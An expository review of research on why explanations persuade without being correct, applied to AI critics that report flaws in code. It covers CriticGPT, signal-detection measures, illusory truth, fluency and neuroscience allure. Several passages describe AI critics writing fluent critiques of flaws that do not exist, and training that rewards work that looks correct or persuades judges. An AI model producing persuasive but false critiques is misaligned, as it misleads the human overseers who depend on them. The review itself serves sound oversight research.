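# Explanations that persuade without being correct, and what they mean for AI critics

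## What an AI critic does, and what it means for an explanation to persuade

An AI critic is a model that examines a piece of work, often another model's, and reports what is wrong with it. Its critique consists of a claim that a flaw exists and an explanation of why it counts as one. An evaluator, usually a person but sometimes another model, then reads the work and the critique and gives the verdict. Critics report both real flaws and false flaws, which are flaws the work does not have, and the evaluator has to tell them apart.

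The explanation should help with that. But psychologists have found that people rate some explanations more highly for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct: the text reads easily, contains technical terms, brings in irrelevant neuroscience, or seems to describe a mechanism. If these features also influence people reading a critique, they could accept a false claim about a flaw that they would have rejected had it been presented clumsily. Researchers have seldom tested this directly with AI critics, so much of the evidence comes from other settings, such as mock juries and people taking advice from a computer.

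### Why evaluators need help

Developers rely on human judgement to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess models reliably, so they built a critic for computer code at OpenAI. Their paid reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code, but caught substantially fewer planted bugs than the critic. Research on the general problem is called scalable oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe it as a search for procedures that let a weaker but trusted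 judge check the output of a stronger system.

Unaided people can also do worse than an AI at checking facts, a simpler task than reviewing code. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 online participants judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, against 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine. The study did not select participants for skill at fact-checking, so professionals might have done better. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the participants' majority votes beat it, 71.3% to 60.5%, which is a fair reason to keep a human evaluator.

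A separate problem is that coding systems produce more code than people can thoroughly review, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). In a talk of the same title, Trębacz said that OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that volume may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything an expert could not understand. The remaining errors may also be the ones that are hard to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges, whether or not it is correct.

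### What the evaluator sees

CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, takes a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside a folder called /safedir. The function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that this check was insecure because a user could get around it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another place on the disk) or a similarly named folder, and it recommended a more robust method. The flaw is real, because a path into a folder called /safedir2 also begins with "/safedir" and would pass the check.

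Now suppose the code had first resolved every link and then compared the path with /safedir/, including the closing slash. Neither trick would work. A critic might still write the same comment, and it would read just as well, because the terms are apt, the attack sounds plausible, and the general warning about such tests is sound. Only an evaluator who went back to the code and knew what to look for would discover that the warning did not apply to it. McAleese and colleagues note that in their own project, contractors may struggle to check critiques that make obscure claims, and that hallucinated bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

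A reported flaw is either real or false, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The names in the table come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty.

| | Evaluator accepts the critique | Evaluator rejects the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | Hit: someone can repair the work | Miss: the flaw stays in |
| False flaw | False alarm: sound work gets changed or marked down | Correct rejection: the evaluator has lost only time |

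The table leaves out flaws that the critic never mentions, since the evaluator has no critique of them to accept or reject. It also doesn't show how important a flaw is. McAleese and colleagues asked their raters about nitpicks as well as hallucinated bugs, and a nitpick can be a real flaw that nobody needs to fix.

Presentation can also mislead a model that acts as the evaluator. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and they favoured specificity, procedural detail and conventional practice even when the flaw lay in those features. Most research on persuasive explanations, however, concerns people.

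### Correct, comprehensible, satisfying, believed, acted on

An explanation can "work" on a reader in several senses, which studies often conflate. It is correct if what it states is true of the work being reviewed. It is comprehensible if the reader can follow it. It is satisfying if the reader rates it as a good explanation; *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) defines satisfaction as a subjective belief of this kind, whether or not people who know the field would agree. The reader believes the explanation if they come to think the flaw it describes exists. The reader acts on it by giving a verdict, changing the code or lowering a grade.

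A correct explanation can be unsatisfying. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* gives the example of a fan who asks why the San Francisco Forty-Niners lost the 2020 Super Bowl and hears that they scored fewer points, which is accurate but useless. People may also wrongly find bad explanations satisfying, and *Levels and kinds of explanation* gives just-so stories as an example.

People can find an explanation more satisfying even when they find it harder to understand. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo took circular explanations, which only restate what they should explain, and replaced ordinary words with technical ones. Among 737 participants, the average satisfaction rating rose by 0.40 of a scale point while the comprehensibility rating fell by 0.48. A study that measured only satisfaction would have missed the fall in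 comprehensibility.

A more satisfying explanation does not necessarily change the verdict either. In their third mock-jury experiment, Gittings and colleagues wrote two versions of a DNA expert's testimony with the same evidence and conclusion. One was clear and confident, and the other was hesitant and colloquial, with "like" scattered through it. Jurors who read the clear version were more satisfied (a mean of 6.06 against 5.67) and rated the expert's expertise more highly, but the version they read had no detectable overall effect on their verdicts. Their satisfaction ratings did predict verdicts, with each extra point associated with about 1.44 times the odds of a guilty vote. Gittings and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall effect to a weak contrast, since both versions scored well, and report an indirect effect through perceived expertise. They may be right. But jurors who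 already leaned towards guilty could have found the prosecution's expert more satisfying for that reason, in which case the correlation would be poor evidence of how explanations affect verdicts. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because jurors were randomly assigned to them.

Believing an explanation is also different from acting on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on research into explainable AI, distinguishes trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire, from reliance, a behaviour that they can observe. A programmer may doubt a critique but still make the change because editing one line is easier than arguing about it, or she may believe the critique but leave the code alone because the flaw is trivial. People can also act on what they have not understood, which is why *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*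 calls approval without comprehension meaningless.

A critique can also identify a real flaw but explain it incorrectly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which a human advisor persuades someone of the right answer with mistaken reasoning, and another in which someone keeps a wrong answer despite an AI's correct explanation. The four outcomes above classify only the flaw, so accepting a real flaw for a bad reason still counts as a hit.

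### Measuring acceptance and discrimination

Acceptance is how often evaluators agree with critiques, whether or not the critiques are correct. Discrimination is how well evaluators tell correct critiques from incorrect ones. We can measure both using H, the share of real flaws that evaluators accept, and F, the share of false flaws that they accept. An evaluator who agrees with every critique has an H and an F of 100%, so H alone doesn't measure discrimination.

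Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat human oversight as a problem in signal detection. Applied to critiques, the theory runs as follows. Each critique leaves the evaluator with some impression of how convincing it is. Impressions vary, but if the evaluator has any ability to discriminate, real flaws seem more convincing on average than false ones. The evaluator accepts whatever lies above a certain cutoff. In the simplest version the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for real flaws and one for false flaws, and discrimination is the distance between their peaks:

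$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell real flaws from false ones, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the same interpretation for any detector of signals in noise. Since z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, researchers with small samples often adjust the counts first. For instance, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials.

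The second measure locates the cutoff:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

When c is 0, the cutoff lies midway between the two peaks. A negative c means the evaluator leans towards accepting critiques, and a positive c means the evaluator leans towards rejecting them. Unlike the raw share of critiques accepted, c does not depend on how many of the critiques were correct.

An example with invented numbers shows why both are necessary. Suppose evaluators see bare claims that a flaw exists in one condition, and the same claims with explanations in another.

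| | Real flaws accepted (H) | False flaws accepted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| With explanations | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Without explanations, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(37%) is −0.33, and the difference rounds to 0.59. With explanations, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, which again gives 0.59. The explanations therefore raise acceptance without changing discrimination. A false flaw with an explanation is accepted 60% of the time, as often as a real flaw without one.

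A team that tested its critic only on code with planted bugs, and looked only at critiques that had found them, would see only the first column, where acceptance of real flaws rose from 60% to 80%. The team might well announce that explanations help people catch bugs, without learning that people given explanations also accepted 23 more of every hundred false flaws.

The word "unchanged" depends on the assumption of two equal bell curves. The raw gap between H and F shrank a little, from 23 percentage points to 20. The z function corrects for the way percentages bunch up towards 0 and 100, but the correction is only as good as that assumption. For small differences, the raw proportions are worth checking too.

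The theory also shows what a merely persuasive feature would do. If technical vocabulary made every critique more convincing by the same amount, both curves would shift upwards together while the cutoff stayed in place. H and F would change just as they would if the evaluator had become more lenient.

Whether higher acceptance does harm depends on how often the critic is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to people who received an AI's recommendation in ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those pooled figures give a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63. People were weak at telling right advice from wrong, and they also took too little advice from systems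 that were right 77% of the time. In one dataset the AI was right about 87% of hotel reviews and unaided people about 51%, and Berger and colleagues calculate that simply accepting more advice would have helped there.

People can also accept an AI's arguments often while barely distinguishing right ones from wrong ones. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant with a record of arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time and one with a record of arguing for right answers persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. True claims had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. The assistants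 were advisors, not critics, but a critic's audience is in a similar position, because it also hears a fluent argument that an answer is wrong and has no answer key.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only so far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An explanation that points to something the evaluator can check, such as a line of code and an input that breaks it, should raise d', while one that is only pleasant or impressive to read should shift c. To find which features of a critic's explanation raise acceptance without raising discrimination, an experiment needs real and false flaws, each explained with and without the feature, and evaluators who must give a verdict, whereas many studies of explanation have asked only for a rating.

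## Text that is easy to process is judged truer

People tend to judge a statement truer when it feels easy to process, even when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the print. Psychologists call this ease fluency and have studied its effect on judgments of truth since the 1970s. It can affect an evaluator who has to decide whether a claim in a critique is true, though nearly all of the evidence concerns short statements, and most of it concerns statements made fluent by repetition.

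### From ease to truth

The usual explanation is that people take the feeling of easy processing as a sign of truth. Suppose a woman who doesn't know where Osorno is reads "Osorno is in Chile". She processes the sentence easily, perhaps because she saw it last week or because the type is clear. She notices the ease as a feeling, though not necessarily where it came from, and becomes more likely to judge the statement true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many possible sources of this ease, including strong contrast between text and background, legible handwriting, a readable font, clear sound and a familiar accent.

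*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) reports that people read repeated questions faster than new ones. The paper also uses a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two answers. Repetition biased people towards answering "true" and, when the analysis included reading time, also sped up the build-up of evidence.

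The feeling that may link ease of processing to judgments of truth is hard to observe. *Is it all about the feeling?* reports an experiment in which repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 2.6 after ten minutes, but priming people with positive or negative material made no detectable difference. If the feeling were simply a pleasant mood, the positive material should have made statements seem truer too. The result counts against mood as the explanation, but it doesn't show that a feeling of ease is responsible.

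A rival account, the referential theory, gives memory a larger role. It holds that a statement seems true when the ideas it mentions fit together in the reader's memory, and that repetition strengthens the links between them. The two accounts are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about a well-written critique. Good prose makes a claim easier to read even when the reader hasn't seen it before. If repetition works mainly through memory, its effects are therefore weak evidence about whether good prose makes a claim seem truer.

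### Repetition

In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and others only once. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts that the repeated statements received higher truth ratings whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment today, people first rate how interesting some statements are, and later judge the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones.

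Researchers can measure the effect by comparing how true people rate a statement the first and second time they encounter it, or by comparing ratings of repeated statements with ratings of new ones. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) used both measures in *The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations by the first measure and 0.53 by the second.

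Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, updated the estimate with 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They had reason to worry about publication bias because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result, and the small studies in their own data tended to show large effects. After correcting for this bias, they put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones.

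Repetition raises acceptance of true and false statements about equally. Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not significant once they controlled for other features of the studies.

Two of their comparisons suggest that the effect could be smaller for evaluators than for people reading trivia. It was only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because they were less ambiguous or because readers are wary of headlines. Repetition also added only 0.10 when people had judged a statement's truth the first time they saw it, compared with 0.42 when they had first done an irrelevant task, such as rating how interesting it was. Evaluators are supposed to judge truth from the start, but one who skims many critiques before assessing any of them is closer to the people who rated interest.

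### Visual contrast and smooth delivery

To test whether ease of processing matters apart from repetition, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied the colour of statements without repeating any. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier ones more often than that. Colour has no bearing on which country a city is in, so the result fits the three-step account well.

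The effect was small, however. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put it at 0.13 standard deviations, about a third of the corrected figure for repetition. Detecting an effect of that size reliably usually takes several hundred participants. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the effect of repetition as very robust but the results for visual contrast as mixed.

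One possible reason is that readers respond more to a change in ease than to ease itself. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* calls this the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a clear statement should seem especially true when it comes unexpectedly after several unclear ones. If that is right, the effect should be weaker when everything on the page is equally legible. Some repetition studies are consistent with this, finding smaller effects when one group sees only repeated statements and another only new ones. But Ye and colleagues found just five estimates from such designs, averaging 0.17 with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so the question is open.

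Ease of processing can also affect how much people think they have learned. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2013 that students who watched a fluent lecture believed they had learned more than students who watched a halting delivery of the same content, although they had not. These students misjudged their own learning, which is a different error from believing a false statement. This suggests that asking evaluators whether they understood a critique is a poor way to find out. A short test would be better, such as asking which input would trigger the reported bug.

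These findings give only modest support to the claim that easier text is more believable. The best-replicated effect comes from repetition, which does more than make a statement easier to read. The manipulation that best isolates ease has a small and unreliable effect. Ease also cannot explain everything that readers like, as Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment with jargon showed.

### When the reader knows better

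Repetition can make a statement seem truer even to people who know enough to see that it is false. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found this effect with statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", which most people have the knowledge to reject. Psychologists had long assumed that fluency matters only when people don't know the answer. In the paper's second experiment, as *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes it, 39 people judged 176 statements. The statements were divided in half in three ways: true or false, likely or unlikely to be familiar facts according to published norms, and repeated from an earlier phase or new. *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods* (Fazio, 2020) found the same effect when people's knowledge was measured before they saw the statements. The earlier study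 measured it afterwards, which could have distorted the results.

Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. Both use three probabilities. K is the chance of using relevant knowledge, which always gives the right answer. F is the chance of relying on fluency, which always gives the answer "true". G is the chance of guessing "true" when using neither knowledge nor fluency. (This F is unrelated to the F in the previous section, which was the share of false flaws accepted.)

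In the first model, people consult their knowledge first. They accept a false statement only if knowledge fails them, and then either through fluency or by guessing:

$$P(\text{"true"}) = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

In the second model, fluency comes first, and people search their knowledge only if they haven't already relied on ease:

$$P(\text{"true"}) = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

If people recognise a false statement as false 60% of the time when they search their memory, K is 0.6. With F at 0.2 and G at 0.5, the chance that they accept the statement is 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.24 if knowledge comes first, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36 if fluency comes first.

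For a true statement, the order makes no difference. People reject it only when they fail to use their knowledge, don't rely on fluency and then guess "false", so in both models the probability of judging it true is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.84. The table adds the case in which fluency has no effect, and gives the discrimination measure d' from the previous section.

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Gap | d' |
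|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fluency (F = 0), either model | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 1.68 |
| Knowledge first, F = 0.2 | 84% | 24% | 60 points | 1.70 |
| Fluency first, F = 0.2 | 84% | 36% | 48 points | 1.35 |

If people consult what they know before relying on fluency, fluency makes them more likely to accept a claim but barely affects their ability to tell true claims from false ones. If they rely on fluency first, it also reduces that ability, because they sometimes judge a claim without using what they know. An evaluator would then sometimes miss that a critique was wrong because it was easy to read, despite knowing enough to notice.

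Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not, but later work has made that result much less secure. Their comparison assumed that people know as much about false statements as about true ones, but it may be easier to confirm that the Pacific is the largest ocean than to reject the claim that the Atlantic is. When Schmidt and Heck reanalysed the original data and let the two kinds of knowledge differ, the knowledge-first model fitted well too. Its estimate of K was 0.68 for familiar true statements but only 0.26 for familiar false ones.

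Schmidt and Heck also ran three experiments, and the results leaned towards repetition making people worse at telling true statements from false ones. In the first, with 170 participants, one group learned that only 30% of the statements were true. Repetition raised that group's acceptance of familiar true statements from 71% to 75%, and of familiar false ones from 15% to 25%. Across the three experiments, repetition narrowed the gap between acceptance of true and false statements in five of the six such groups. Schmidt and Heck nevertheless concluded that they could not reject the knowledge-first model, provided that people know different amounts about true and false statements.

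*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) instead favours the knowledge-first model. It reanalysed seven earlier data sets with modified versions of both models and found neither clearly better. It also notes that the 2015 study counted a false statement as "known" even if only 60% of the norming sample had answered it correctly. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the obvious ones, and only the knowledge-first model fitted. In a second experiment, with 126 students, some statements came with a hint that helped people recall the relevant fact. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the other model but did not fit well, and the hints did not reduce the effect of repetition.

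So the order is unsettled, although secure knowledge probably offers some protection. The dispute matters less for an evaluator who knows little about the claim being judged. If K falls to 0.1 while F and G stay the same, the models predict that people will accept a false statement 54% and 56% of the time, compared with 45% without fluency. A reviewer facing an obscure claim about how a library handles file paths may be in roughly that position. She would need to raise K by running the code or reading the documentation.

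### Where ease is a reasonable guide

Trusting fluency can be rational. Pantazi and colleagues cite Reber and Unkelbach (2010), among others, for the view that believing what one reads is efficient where most information is accurate. If people encounter true statements more often than false ones, a statement that feels easy because they have seen it before is more likely to be true than one they have never seen. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* shows formally that giving more credence to repeated statements makes a person's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors.

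Suppose a source names the capital of some country correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of four wrong cities at random. A reader should give a single answer an 80% chance of being right. If the source answers again independently and names the same city, the chance rises to about 98%, because the same error is unlikely to occur twice. But if the source is only repeating its first answer, the chance is still 80%. In the laboratory, the experimenter chooses which statements to repeat, so repetition carries no information about whether they are true. Participants may be applying a sensible rule where it doesn't work.

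People should rely less on familiarity to judge truth when familiar claims are often false, but they seem slow to adjust. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, repetition raised acceptance even among participants who knew that most of the statements were false. Ye and colleagues likewise found no relation between the share of true statements in a study and the size of the repetition effect. However, participants spent no more than about an hour in these unusual conditions, after a lifetime in which familiar claims had mostly been true.

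Unkelbach showed in 2007 that people judge easy-to-process statements less true after training with feedback in which such statements tend to be false. But Silva and colleagues found that people learned this reversal more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. In a second experiment that varied both, a reversal learned with colour did not carry over to repeated statements. An evaluator who learns to distrust polished formatting might therefore still believe a false claim she has already seen several times.

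### When a language model writes both the true and the false text

Judging truth by fluency is defensible only if true text is easier to process than false text, at least on average. There is some reason to expect this of human writers. A reviewer who understands a bug can usually describe it clearly, whereas someone who is confused about the code often writes a confused comment. Suppose that 70% of a human reviewer's critiques are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones are clearly written but only 40% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 critiques, 56 will be clear and correct and 12 will be clear and wrong. A clear critique is then right 82% of the time, compared with 44% for an unclear one.

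A language model can write grammatical, well-organised prose about a bug that doesn't exist. If 70% of its critiques are correct, and 95% of both the correct and incorrect ones are clear, then a clear critique is still correct only 70% of the time. An evaluator who has learned from human colleagues to treat clarity as a sign of correctness will put the figure at 82%. This habit does no harm when the critique is correct, so she could take a long time to notice that it is misplaced.

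This argument is an inference from how the cue works, and the trivia experiments do not test it. It also depends on the critic. A model's false critiques might be vaguer or more hedged than its true ones, and then ease of reading would still be some evidence that a critique is correct. Researchers could check this by asking readers who haven't seen the code to rate how easy the critiques are to follow, then comparing the ratings for real and false flaws. Training that rewards critics for convincing their readers would probably shrink any difference.

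It is less certain whether uniformly good prose makes readers more likely to accept critiques. If readers respond mainly to changes in ease, as the discrepancy hypothesis holds, they may stop noticing fluency when every critique is fluent. Fluency would then have little effect on acceptance, and it still wouldn't help anyone tell a real flaw from a false one. It could still affect acceptance when a fluent critique appears next to a clumsy human objection, because the evaluator would notice a difference in fluency that may have nothing to do with who is right.

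## Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations of behaviour

Like readable writing, irrelevant content can make an explanation more persuasive, and psychologists have studied the influence of such content most closely with neuroscience. Readers tend to rate an explanation of human behaviour more highly when it mentions the brain, whether or not the mention explains anything. Psychologists call this the seductive allure effect. It became famous in 2008, along with a related finding about brain pictures that has since largely failed to replicate. Researchers still disagree about whether the effect extends to other sciences.

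### The original experiments

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, wrote good and bad explanations for 18 psychological findings. The good explanations were mostly ones that researchers in the field had offered, while the bad ones only restated the finding. Both kinds came with or without neuroscience that made no difference to their logic, and participants rated how satisfying they were from −3 to +3.

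*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of the items with light edits. It concerns the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when only 50% do. The good explanation is that people "have trouble switching their point of view" and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that they "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which only restates the finding. The neuroscience versions of both explanations opened with the claim that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. That claim locates the curse in the brain but doesn't explain why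 people misjudge what others know.

Three groups took part: 81 people without training in neuroscience, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, and 48 experts. All three rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the untrained participants' ratings of bad explanations but barely changed their ratings of good ones. It also raised the students' ratings of bad explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, describe the students' attraction to neuroscience as stronger than the untrained group's. The experts rated bad explanations no higher with neuroscience than without it, and they rated good explanations lower with it, apparently because they counted an irrelevant sentence as a fault.

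The students' ratings are weak evidence that a little training makes people more easily persuaded by irrelevant neuroscience. There were only 22 students, and each rated explanations with and without neuroscience, whereas each untrained participant saw only one kind. Later studies have tended to find larger effects when the same person sees both.

The untrained group's result matters because readers will find it harder to tell bad explanations from good ones if neuroscience makes only the bad ones more appealing. Evidence collected since 2008 supports a general rise in appeal more consistently than it supports the claim, often repeated in later papers, that the effect is strongest for bad explanations.

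### Objections to the design

The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, called the 2008 paper excellent but argued that its data allowed only modest conclusions. The versions with neuroscience were longer and contained two apparent explanations, one psychological and one neural. This complexity could have impressed readers whatever the subject. Neuroskeptic suggested adding a condition with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues had conceded that other kinds of information might have the same effect.

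The comparison between the groups is also hard to interpret. The experts were 27 on average and the others 20, and the groups may have differed in education or interests as well as in knowledge of neuroscience. Neuroskeptic complained that the paper didn't report where the untrained participants came from, although Weisberg and colleagues later described them as students from an introductory psychology pool. The neuroscience added about one point on a seven-point scale, which isn't enough information to tell whether the effect is large.

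Neuroskeptic also suggested reading the paper with extra care, because many psychologists were already annoyed by newspapers decorating stories with brain scans and so were inclined to believe a study that supported their view.

### Length, and choosing between two explanations

Other researchers had tried to rule out length as the cause by padding the explanations that lacked neuroscience. As Weisberg and colleagues recount, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found that added neuroscience raised ratings but added social psychology did not. But the padding might have lowered ratings because it seemed less relevant than the neuroscience. In their first study, Weisberg and colleagues therefore both padded the plain explanations with superfluous psychology and cut the neuroscience versions to the length of the originals. Each participant read four explanations, either all long or all short,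 and either all with neuroscience or all without. The number of participants is 322 in the abstract but 381 in the method section.

| | Mean rating with the feature | Mean rating without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation (against circular) | 0.58 | −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Greater length | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently, so the appeal of neuroscience is not just an effect of length. If their effects add, a long explanation with neuroscience is rated 0.45 of a point higher than a short one without it. This is more than half the increase an explanation gets from actually explaining the behaviour.

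The result for length calls for some caution, because women rated long explanations well above short ones (0.38 against −0.03) but men did not (0.27 against 0.33). Weisberg and colleagues had not expected this difference and could not explain it. However, Kikas (2003) had earlier found a preference for longer explanations too. If the preference holds for critiques, a language model can easily exploit it, because it can write an extra paragraph in seconds.

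The best-fitting statistical model contained no interaction between neuroscience and explanation quality, so there was no clear sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. The effect varied by item. It was largest for a finding about how men and women differ in spatial reasoning, and slightly negative for one about seeing and imagining objects.

Neuroscience also had little effect in an item on the attentional blink, a lapse in noticing the second of two things shown in quick succession. The neuroscience in that item was in a separate sentence, which may have made its irrelevance easier to see.

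In the second study, people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or answered that both were equal. The abstract reports 255 participants and the method section 260. People chose the good explanation on 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain and on 72.0% when both did, but on 51.7% when only the bad one did. That is still above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

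The fall is weaker evidence of seduction than it looks. Weisberg and colleagues counted "both are equal" as a wrong answer, so some people who were marked wrong did not prefer the bad explanation. The fall also came mainly from undergraduates. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, showed no significant difference between the condition without neuroscience and the one where only the bad explanation had it. No condition added neuroscience to only the good explanation, so the study cannot show whether it would have helped a good explanation just as much.

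In the two conditions with neuroscience, 58% of participants' written justifications used a brain-related word, and in 84% of those the participant counted the neuroscience in the explanation's favour. One participant found an explanation more factual because it mentioned "brain parts and stuff". Others recognised that the neuroscience added nothing, including a Mechanical Turk worker who complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

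A third study compared explanations that used plain phrases such as "brain scans" with ones that used technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both kinds had an average rating of 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience, although the first study's participants had rated those. A plain reference to the brain was therefore enough to raise ratings, even if technical terms can also make an explanation seem to fill a gap.

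### The brain, or any more basic science?

Weisberg and colleagues considered several reasons for the effect. People may doubt that psychology is a real science and welcome support from a harder one. They may be intuitive dualists, who think of the mind as separate from the brain and are struck to hear that it depends on the brain. They may mistake the brain for an additional cause. Or they may like reductive explanations in general, which account for something in terms of a more basic science. If this last reason is right, irrelevant chemistry should make an explanation in biology seem better.

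Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested the last idea with 259 people. They ranked six fields from top to bottom as social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. One group read explanations that stayed within the field of the finding, while the other read explanations of the same length that included material from the next field down. For physics, the lowest field, the extra material referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

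One item was about why male anole lizards, which bob their heads in courtship, also do so when other males are near. The good explanation was that males are territorial and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad explanation was that males are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions of both added at the end that aggressive behaviour is associated with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones.

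On a scale from −3 to +3, reductive explanations averaged 1.26 and the others 1.04. Quality mattered far more; good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. When Hopkins and colleagues analysed each field separately, the reductive material had a statistically significant benefit only in psychology. In physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, the benefit fell just short of significance. In social science, explanations with added psychology scored lower than those without it (0.90 against 1.13).

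That reversal counts against the idea that readers generally prefer reductive explanations. It counts equally against the rival idea that readers defer to prestigious sciences, because the same participants rated psychology above the social sciences for rigour, difficulty and prestige. The more fundamental field may impress readers only if they see it as a hard science, but the study did not test this.

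Another weakness of the lizard item is that the sentence about hormones mentioned aggression, the real reason for the head-bobbing, while the bad explanation did not. A reader given the bad explanation could have worked out the right answer from that sentence. Experts had checked that the reductive material added nothing to the good explanation, but that explanation already mentioned aggression. Some of the apparent allure in this item could therefore be a sensible response to better information.

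Among Mechanical Turk workers, the reductive material helped bad explanations more than good ones, raising ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. Hopkins and colleagues found no such interaction among undergraduates.
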